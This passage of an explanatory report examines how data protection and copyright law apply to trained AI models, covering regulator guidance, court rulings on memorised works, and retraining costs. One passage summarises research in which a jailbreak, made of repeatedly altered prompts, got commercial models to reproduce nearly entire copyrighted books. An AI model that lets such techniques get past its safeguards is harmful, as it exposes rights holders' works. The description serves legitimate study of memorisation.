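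The examples differ in too many ways to show which fact is decisive. The public figure's information is of public interest, while the claimant's is private and has already appeared in outputs. The insurance model is also presumably cheaper to retrain. The treasurer's case falls between these two, because the treasurer is a private person whose address has appeared in the answers of a very expensive model. The first half of CNIL's test strongly favours the treasurer. Under the second half, the developer probably would not have to retrain for this request alone, but it would have to do something.

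CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. A developer may retrain periodically so that one run deals with several requests. It must then give its users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated one. If retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, CNIL recommends other measures, chiefly output filters. The developer must show that these measures are effective and that users can't get around them. CNIL prefers filters that catch personal data in general to filters based on a list of people who have complained.

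CNIL also recommends that developers tell requesters whether they interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model. Otherwise, the treasurer might receive a letter confirming deletion from the dataset and reasonably assume that the model had changed too.

CNIL warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse because of technical difficulty, if techniques for unlearning or for identifying people in a model improve. To act on this warning, a developer would need to keep a record of refused requests and revisit them, so those requests would stay in its backlog. The developer would also need a justification for keeping the record, since it would name people who had asked for their data to be erased.

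### The deadline and the recipients

Article 12 gives the controller one month to tell the requester what it has done. The controller can take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the requester about the delay within the first month. Article 17 separately requires erasure "without undue delay". In its guidance on access requests, the EDPB accepts a temporary surge, for example after publicity, as a reason for an extension, but it expects organisations with large amounts of data to handle their normal volume on time. A developer that receives requests every day would have trouble relying on this reason.

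If a training run takes D months and the developer starts a new one every T months, a person who sends a request just after a run begins waits up to T + D months for a model trained without their data. To meet the three-month limit when a run takes two months, the developer would have to start a run every month, and the runs would overlap. When the developer can't retrain in time, CNIL allows it to consider filtering the outputs until the next training run.

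Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to notify everyone to whom it has disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL suggests sending these notices automatically through software interfaces, or at least logging who has downloaded a dataset. It also suggests licences that require recipients to make the same removals. These measures only work if the developer sets them up before distributing anything. A download counter like CommonPool's does not record whom to notify.

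### The UK and Irish regulators

The ICO published its conclusions from the consultation in December 2024. Developers had argued that retraining was impractical or impossible, and one large developer wanted the companies that deploy models to be mainly responsible for people's rights. The ICO replied that controllers need ways to honour requests about both the training data and, where a model contains personal data, the model itself. It found that developers had not provided clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures. It said that output filters "may not be sufficient" because they leave the data in the model, and that developers without effective tools might be processing data unlawfully, depending on their legal basis. The ICO's post announcing the results, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), also reported a serious lack of transparency about training data,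 which makes it hard for people to know where to send a request.

The regulator then spent two years examining developers directly. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways to exercise data rights and tougher checks on safeguards. An eleventh company, xAI, is under formal investigation over its chatbot Grok. The specific examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern documentation. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple promised to add details to its privacy documentation and legitimate-interest assessment.

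The treasurer could learn more from such documents about how a developer uses personal data, but they don't remove an address from a model. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepts that removal from a trained model is still an open problem. In the statement that Privacy Laws & Business quote, the ICO acknowledges that current training practices make compliance technically challenging and says it is raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government. In 2024 it had pressed developers to find effective tools. By 2026 it was also asking whether the law needed attention, and it had no established removal method to recommend.

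The Irish regulator has tried to influence products before they launch. DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, and the right to object is one of its main subjects. It describes a voluntary process in which companies consult the regulator before they begin processing data. This timing suits the right to object because an objection made before training can keep data out of the weights.

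The DPC monitored Meta as it introduced forms for people to object to training on their public posts, and required the company to report on how well its safeguards worked. LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it planned to use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025). Its users could opt out in their account settings. These measures reach people who have an account and read their notifications, so the treasurer, whose address someone else put on a choir's website, would not be notified.

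Erasure was already a common source of disputes before these cases. *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson, reports that erasure accounted for 14% of the complaints the DPC received in 2024, behind access to data at 34% and fair processing at 17%. The figures cover all industries and don't show how many complaints concerned AI.

### The EDPB's draft guidelines

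The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 focus mainly on what developers do before training. The EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, and it counts this among the harms to weigh against the developer's interest. A developer can improve its position by letting people object, without giving reasons, before it collects any data, or by keeping an opt-out list where people provide details that identify them on particular websites. The EDPB treats these measures as extra safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires.

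The most specific instructions about the weights concern *special categories* of data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing these unless a listed exception applies. A developer that scrapes the web will collect some of this data by accident, and the EDPB proposes to treat the developer somewhat like a search engine. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and takes effect when someone asks for a result to be removed.

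A developer could receive similar treatment if its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, it collected the sensitive data unintentionally, and it could not readily have known what it was collecting. It would also have to prevent the data from spreading. It must filter during collection, delete sensitive data from its datasets as soon as it finds them, and test whether such data can be extracted from the model. If sensitive data still appear in an answer, the developer must block them immediately, for example with a stronger output filter. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning, once a method can guarantee deletion.

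Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the comparison. It argues that a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone, while a developer can only hide what remains in the weights. It concludes that the draft in effect asks developers for a good record of effort (sources excluded, filters applied, requests honoured) rather than a measurable reduction in the intrusion. The point about search engines is sound, though they also leave the original web page untouched. The bigger difference the treasurer would notice is in reliability, because removing one search result is much simpler than blocking every wording of a question that might produce an address.

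The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, and the EDPB may change the text before it adopts a final version.

### The Digital Omnibus and California

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model despite precautions. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of outputs, for example with a filter.

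Matheson expected intense lobbying over the package in January 2026. On 14 October, Jameson wrote in *Mind the gap*, a comparison of the UK and EU rules, that no condition in Article 9 fits model development neatly, so the exception had evidently not taken effect by then. Until the EU adopts the amendments, developers have to answer requests under the existing articles.

California has settled by statute the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. However, the right to delete is narrower than in Europe because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the CCPA excludes much publicly available information altogether. Someone who typed their address into a chatbot therefore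 has a much stronger claim than someone whose address a crawler found on a choir's website. The business has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend this once by another 45.

### Exclusion, filtering or withdrawal

Developers and campaigners disagree about what the law requires in an ordinary case. Under the most modest answer, prospective exclusion, privacy teams delete the source data wherever they are stored and exclude the person from all future training, but leave existing models alone. Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends this approach in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published on the website of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion, while unlearning isn't yet reliable enough to be the basis of compliance. Kota also argues that retraining would do little for one person's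 privacy, because that person's influence on the model is diluted across billions of weights.

Kota attaches three conditions: the original training must have been lawful, the request must come from a single person, and tests must already show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any condition isn't met, the company should reconsider including the removal in a planned retraining. Kota also says no regulator has tested the position in enforcement.

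With those conditions, the argument fits the GDPR fairly well, because a model that holds nothing about the treasurer has nothing to erase. The argument therefore depends mostly on the tests, which can miss memorised text. Dilution is a poor substitute for testing, since models memorise repeated items at far above the average rate. Exclusion is also less certain than Kota implies. The developer can audit the removal of a record it has found, but twenty online directories may hold the same address in other forms.

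The condition about a single person becomes harder to defend as requests accumulate. If one retraining run costs C and can carry out n removals, each removal costs C/n, so a run that would be disproportionate for one person may be reasonable for ten thousand. A developer that assesses every request separately never divides the cost this way, because it compares one person's interest with the whole of C each time. The periodic retraining that CNIL suggests avoids this problem, although CNIL considers one request by itself in its example of the public figure.

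Industry respondents to the UK ICO's consultation said developers should handle correction and erasure with output filters in the application rather than by retraining. The Hamburg data protection authority's view of language models would fully support this, since it leaves only inputs and outputs for the law to regulate. Under the EDPB's opinion, however, a filter can't count as erasure if the personal data is in the weights. Privacy World goes further, arguing that filters don't reduce the interference with people's rights at all, because they only stop the data from appearing in outputs.

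That last claim is too strong for the treasurer, who mainly wants strangers to stop getting the address. A filter that reliably blocks it removes most of the harm. Article 21 weighs the treasurer's interests against the developer's, so a good filter can help the developer justify keeping the model as it is. CNIL similarly lets filters replace retraining only where retraining would be disproportionate. But a filter can't help where the law doesn't allow this weighing, as when the developer had no lawful basis for using the data. Civil society groups also told the ICO that users can easily bypass filters with carefully written prompts.

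Civil society respondents took the strictest position in the consultation. According to the ICO's summary, they argued that developing and deploying a model is unlawful if the developer can't uphold people's rights over it, and that the developer must retrain on data it may lawfully use. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of honouring rights, but they opposed untested methods and rejected innovation as an excuse. If regulators agreed, many existing language models would have to be withdrawn.

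As a general rule, this argument goes further than the GDPR. The rights to object and to erasure both have limits, and Article 11 expressly provides for controllers that can't identify people. A developer that can't carry out one removal may therefore not be breaking the law. The argument is much stronger when a developer can't carry out any removals, including those it has no ground to refuse. The ICO's warning about possible unlawfulness is aimed at developers in roughly that position.

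It is still disputed whether developers may rely on a difficulty they created themselves. CNIL counts the cost of retraining in their favour. Campaigners can point to Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their processing from the design stage. A developer that trained a model in 2019 might plausibly say it hadn't expected thousands of removal requests, but one that starts a training run now can't.

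## Does copyright law reach the trained model?

The illustrator whose drawing of a fox in a raincoat ended up in a training dataset would normally turn to copyright law rather than the GDPR. Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies it, so what a takedown request covers depends on whether the model's weights are a copy of the drawing. If they are, the illustrator can demand that the developer change or withdraw the model; otherwise, the demand covers only the file in the dataset and any output that reproduces the drawing.

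In Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker separates three possible infringements: copying works for training, the model itself, and output that resembles a work. The status of the model matters most when training took place outside Europe. Copyright is territorial, so European courts ordinarily apply European law only to copying in Europe. A developer that trained in the United States may have made no copies in Europe, unless the weights it later offered there count as a copy.

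### How much of a book is in the weights?

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in models whose weights anyone can download. They took books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training, and cut them into overlapping 100-token passages. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

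This calculation doesn't require the model to write anything. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀. For that product to reach one half, the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average across the 50 tokens. A model can rarely do that with a novelist's prose by guessing.

Passages that met this standard covered 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and 4.4% in an earlier Llama model of similar size. In Llama 3.1 70B, they covered 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. The models had memorised little or nothing of most books. A later version of the paper showed that Llama 3.1 70B could write out almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words alone.

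Commercial developers usually keep their weights private and add safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if it did. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

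The researchers then counted how much of the book appeared in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. For the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a jailbreak and, without one, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. They do show that safeguards around a model can fail to prevent the extraction of nearly all of a book memorised in its weights.

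If memorisation makes the weights a copy, the same file can be a copy of one novel and not of another. J. K. Rowling's publisher would have strong evidence against Llama 3.1 70B, and Richard Kadrey would have very little. A developer that receives a thousand takedown requests can't settle them all by testing one book, because each claim depends on how much of that work the model has memorised.

### The Munich judgments

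GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It compared the outputs with the lyrics, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised them. EU law gives rights holders control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) explains that the court therefore considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability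 parameters. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company controls the architecture and training data that determine what the model can reproduce.

The court also refused to apply the *TDM exception*, the EU rule on text and data mining. It reasoned that the exception covers the preparatory copying that analysis requires, but not storing the lyrics in the finished model, which directly interferes with the rights holder's ability to exploit them. The court granted GEMA an injunction and damages, and ordered OpenAI to disclose information about its use of the lyrics.

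The same court extended this reasoning to sound in 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose product generates songs from short prompts. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements of six sample compositions: copying them for training in the United States, reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model, making them available by offering the model, and reproducing them in its outputs. The court compared the weights to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song. It also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because the company got them by circumventing YouTube's download restrictions.

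The court ordered Suno to stop, but German injunctions normally leave the defendant to work out how to comply. A developer in Suno's position could retrain the model without the songs, alter the weights so that nobody can recover them, or stop offering the model in Germany. Relying on a filter alone would be risky, because the court treated the memorised songs as an infringement separate from the outputs. If higher courts agree, a takedown request will apply to the weights whenever the requester can prove memorisation. Both judgments come from a court of first instance, so an appeal could still overturn that result.

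The comparison with an MP3 file is only partly convincing. It fits a song that the model can reproduce, because a file can contain music without containing readable notes. But an MP3 file holds one known song that any player can restore, while a model holds fragments of some of the millions of works it was trained on, and nobody can tell which ones without testing.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

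A week before the OpenAI judgment, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, originally complained about the training, the outputs and the model. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK, and it dropped the output claim after Stability AI blocked the prompts concerned.

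That left a claim for *secondary infringement*, which covers people who import or distribute an infringing copy that someone else made. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an "article" under UK law can be intangible, so downloadable weights could qualify. But the judge held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights without storing the photographs in them.

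The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs, so the London court didn't have to decide what happens when a claimant proves memorisation. GEMA's case depended on proving it. An illustrator who can make a model reproduce the fox could try to distinguish the Getty judgment on this ground, though the judgment's general statement that the model stores no works would be an obstacle. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

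### When is a work "in" a model?

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because a model may produce the work on one attempt and something else on the next. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract from it.

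Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, since the opening words are enough to retrieve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case because it could reproduce nearly the whole book, but only after a jailbreak, and a court would have to decide whether that is straightforward. A passage that stands out statistically but has a probability of 1 in 10²⁷ would not count as a copy, even though researchers can show that the model memorised it.

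Under the functional test, the same weights could also count as a copy in one system but not in another. A good filter makes a work difficult to extract, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the filter, and the work may become easy to extract. Lemley and Cooper consider the result of their test unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the leading cases, though the test does not obviously favour developers whose models reproduce whole books when prompted.

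Critics of the Munich reasoning want a narrower definition of a copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that a copy exists only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This definition would exclude text that appears only after an elaborate attack, but it might not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is normal use.

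ICTRecht's *Memorisation and copyright infringement* reports no consensus among lawyers on whether memorisation infringes copyright, and points out that distributing a model might itself make the memorised works available to the public. If so, every site offering a model's published weights could become a target for takedown requests. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision by the EU's highest court could push Europe towards AI services from foreign multinationals without resolving creators' complaints about consent and payment.

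### The opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot had summarised an article about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A court in Budapest referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges have begun deliberating and do not have to follow it. As of 4 November 2026, no date had been set for the judgment.

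Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. According to the CJEU's press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher also relied on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, but he did not consider training an online use.

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) still discusses training, for completeness. Szpunar takes the view that using works to train a language model involves reproducing them, and he treats the stages up to and including training separately from "the trained model in itself". The press release reports his conclusion that the TDM exception generally permits training, but it gives no conclusion on whether finished weights are a copy. Szpunar also warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are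 provisional. Hacker predicted in 2025 that the Court could probably avoid ruling on the model's status, and it will do so if it follows Szpunar's advice on admissibility.

Szpunar's advice on outputs is more likely to affect the judgment. Gemini fetches web pages while composing an answer, and he treats this as an online use of the articles. Publishers do not own the facts, so a chatbot may report the plan about the dolphins. It can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures against that use.

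A publisher could use this reasoning to demand better controls on a chatbot's answers without proving anything about its weights. But the demand would have to concern the article's expression, and a filter that catches long quotations may miss a close paraphrase.

### What an opt-out does, and when

The text and data mining (TDM) exception in Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for TDM, including for commercial purposes, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate way, which for online material means in machine-readable form.

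Lawyers have disagreed about whether training a generative model is text and data mining. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Hacker thinks training fits that definition. Others argue that legislators had more limited analysis in mind, and that generative models can compete with the works they analyse.

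Szpunar agrees with Hacker. EU copyright exceptions must also pass a *three-step test*: they must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder. He concludes that the exception passes when applied to training. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) notes that the opinion accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. The opinion also says that individual licences would have considerable transaction costs.

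KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, in Szpunar's view, developers can rely on the exception only if they avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and obey robots.txt and Google-Extended, the setting through which websites can refuse training by Google. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use may count as a refusal if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

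The word "current" matters for old datasets. In December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture LAION had downloaded in 2021. The picture agency's website had a notice in ordinary language prohibiting automated use, but the photographer hadn't shown that software in 2021 could interpret it. A notice that didn't protect a picture from a crawl in 2021 could therefore protect it from one in 2026.

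Article 4 doesn't say what happens when an opt-out arrives after training. The most natural reading is that the opt-out must exist when someone makes the copy. Suppose a developer downloads the fox illustration in January and trains a model in March, and the illustrator opts out in June. The earlier copying would remain lawful if the developer met the other conditions, but downloading the illustration again in July would be unlawful.

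It is less clear what the developer may do with the file it already has. A new training run in September would make new copies after the opt-out, so the illustrator could reasonably argue that the exception no longer applies. The developer could reply that Article 4 lets it keep its January copy for as long as the mining requires. That argument is weaker if the developer is training an entirely new model than if it is finishing work on the old one.

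If the March weights aren't a copy, the June opt-out doesn't affect them. If the model memorised the fox, it infringes under the Munich court's reasoning whether or not the illustrator ever opted out, because the TDM exception doesn't cover memorisation. A creator who missed the chance to opt out could still make a takedown request about the model, but would need evidence of memorisation. A creator who opted out in time wouldn't need that evidence for a claim about the training copies, but that claim alone wouldn't show that the weights must change.

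Opting out can also hurt publishers. Szpunar says that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need access to their articles. Schrepel objects that, as the same opinion acknowledges, Google uses the same bots for search and for fetching pages for its chatbot, so blocking them may make a publisher less visible in search results. A newspaper may have no substitute for that search traffic, even though the chatbot can use another newspaper. Google-Extended reduces this problem for training, but it doesn't separate ordinary search from every other use of a page.

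### The AI Act and the complaint channel

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover identifying and obeying opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, including with state-of-the-art technology. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that developers can't gain an advantage by training in countries with weaker rules. Copyright rules don't usually reach this far, and it is uncertain how far a preamble can extend them.

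The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't give individual illustrators a right to have their work removed from a model. Szpunar mentions that rights holders can use the Act's public summary of training data to check whether developers respect their opt-outs, but the summary is unlikely to list a small portfolio site.

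The voluntary Code of Practice gives rights holders a more direct route. Developers that sign its copyright chapter must name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rights holders and their representatives, including collecting societies such as GEMA. Complaints must be precise and substantiated, and must concern the developer's commitments under the chapter, which include obeying opt-outs, avoiding pirate sites when crawling and taking proportionate measures to prevent infringing outputs.

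Developers must handle complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. They may decline to act if a complaint is clearly unfounded or if they have already answered an identical one from the same rights holder. The code sets no specific deadline and requires no particular remedy, so an accepted complaint might lead to exclusion from the next crawl, a better filter or only a reply. Like the GDPR's rule on repetitive requests, the rule on identical complaints doesn't limit how many different people can complain.

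In a report described by Scharrenberg and Sun, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee calls for itemised lists of the copyrighted works used in training and suggests that failure to provide them could itself count as infringement. Such lists would make requests easier to target and would probably increase their number. The report is a political demand and doesn't change the law.

### Takedown notices in the United States

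Rights holders are used to a much faster procedure for websites. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects online services from damages for material their users upload. To keep this protection, a service must promptly remove a file when it receives a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and give the service enough information to find the infringing material.

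This arrangement works at very large volumes because each notice identifies a file, usually by its web address, and the platform can remove that file without touching the others. The fox has no such address in the model's weights. The developer also chose the training data and made the model, so it usually can't claim that it was storing the material for a user. Section 512 protects services that remove material on request, but it doesn't create a general duty to do so. A developer outside its protection can ignore a notice and defend itself under ordinary copyright law.

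A rights holder can still send a takedown notice to a platform where someone has posted an infringing AI-generated picture, or to a service that hosts a training dataset. In 2023, the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to have the Books3 dataset removed from a site that distributed it.

If a user uploads a model's weights to a hosting platform, a takedown notice could in principle target the whole file. The rights holder would claim that the weights contain a copy of the work, and the platform would have to remove the entire model or risk losing its protection. One memorised song could then make a model with thousands of legitimate uses unavailable on that platform. The platform could restore the model after the uploader submitted a counter-notice, unless the rights holder went to court.

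### Destruction and fair use

After a full trial, a US judge can order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies under section 503 of the Copyright Act. The order can also cover the moulds, masters, negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. A model's weights might therefore qualify for destruction either as a copy of a memorised work or as an article that can be used to reproduce it. The second argument doesn't require the weights to be a copy, but it still depends on an infringement and on the model being able to reproduce the work.

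For a model, destruction would presumably mean deleting the weights and every backup the developer controls. This would eliminate everything the model had learned, including from works whose owners had licensed them or never objected. It would not affect copies other people had already downloaded unless the order also bound those people. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so it could choose a milder remedy, such as retraining or disabling certain outputs. German law similarly allows the destruction of unlawful copies, but not when it would be disproportionate.

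As with retraining under the GDPR, a remedy that is disproportionate for one memorised poem may be reasonable for ten thousand books, especially if the developer cannot reliably remove them individually.

A court can order a model destroyed only if there was infringement, and US developers usually rely on *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them about training.

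Early rulings differ on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. In 2025, two federal judges in California decided that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that fair use did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, and the parties settled that part of the dispute. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge emphasised that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. A Delaware court rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, mainly because Ross had trained its legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing product.

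The Munich court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and found infringement after about thirty pages of fair use analysis. It reached a different result from the California judges, but the facts also differed because Suno had circumvented download restrictions. The Munich court's reading of US law doesn't bind US courts.

None of the US training cases settles whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. As Lemley and Cooper explain, developers concede that their training datasets contain copies and defend those copies as fair use. US courts have rejected the broader theory that a model is automatically a *derivative work* (an adaptation, such as a translation or film version) of everything it was trained on. A rights holder who wants to claim that the weights infringe copyright therefore needs evidence that the model memorised a particular work,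 as GEMA did in Munich. Even then, the developer could argue that keeping the memorised copy is fair use, though that argument would be weaker if users could easily get the work from the model instead of buying it.

### Why style is different

Many illustrators object most strongly to pictures that imitate their style, but copyright usually doesn't prevent these. It protects an author's expression in a particular work, but not ideas, methods or general styles. Anyone may paint an animal in rainwear with loose watercolour outlines, but copying the composition, posture and details of the illustrator's own fox could infringe copyright, even if no part of the new picture is identical.

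The line is less clear for longer works. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that EU law can protect narrative structure, characters and stylistic choices as well as exact wording. Copying many of these elements together from one novel could therefore infringe copyright even if no sentence were the same. This is compatible with the general rule, because the claim would still concern the author's original choices in a particular novel and wouldn't give the author control over a way of writing.

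Their experiment also shows how hard it would be to act on a request about style. They trained small Llama models further on translated historical Dutch literature and used another language model to judge how closely the outputs resembled the originals in style. The additional training increased the resemblance, and an approximate unlearning method reduced it considerably but left detectable traces. But the models' outputs already resembled the works somewhat before the additional training. A similar style is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on an author's work, and removing that author's books might not remove the resemblance. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts still need to check how the automated scores relate to infringement.

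## What does retraining cost, and how often can it be done?

Only retraining guarantees that the removed data had no influence on the weights, so researchers judge every other remedy against it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the ideal result of unlearning as the output of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition, under which a removal is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the item would. The definition uses probabilities because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. Comparing two sets of weights can't show whether a removal was exact, because models trained on different data may have similar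 weights. Exactness depends on whether the developer followed the right procedure, and proving that to an outsider is a separate problem.

### What a developer has to keep

A developer can't retrain without the rest of the training data, and CNIL doesn't expect developers to keep that data just for retraining. Downloading it again is a poor substitute for keeping it, because many of the links will have stopped working.

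The developer also needs a lasting record of what it removed, so that it can remove the same material from every later dataset. Finding the material can be a large job. The researchers at Gray and Smith's roundtable thought a developer could train a classifier to find every passage of the first *Harry Potter* book in a dataset, but doubted that anyone could do this for every copyrighted text.

The record must also cover synthetic data. If the old model wrote the treasurer's address into training text for the new one, the new model can learn the address from that text even if the retraining run excludes the choir's contact page.

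### Current estimates

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is one of the few recent leading models with a detailed public cost estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI puts its training at about $490 million, based on 246 million hours of use of Nvidia's H100 chip at roughly $2 an hour. Epoch inferred the hours largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. The environmental cost, which CNIL also takes into account, is even less certain. Epoch estimates emissions of about 150,000 tonnes of CO₂, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

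Smaller companies spend far less. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing budgets when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million (22.6%) and $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million (12.3%). Each figure covers all the models the company released in roughly a year. For OpenAI in 2024, the estimate is about $500 million out of $5 billion. Epoch AI counted only the runs that produced released models, not the experiments that prepared for them.

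A developer that retrains to remove data already has a working recipe, so it can skip most of those experiments and much of the staff cost, which Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* puts at 29–49% of development costs. The price of the final run is therefore a reasonable estimate of what retraining costs, although the developer also has to test the new model before releasing it.

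Retraining a small model can be affordable. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites 184,000 chip-hours for the original training of a language model with 7 billion weights. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $370,000. Anyone who claims that retraining is too expensive needs to specify the model, because training costs can differ between models by a factor of more than a thousand.

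### A thousand requests a month

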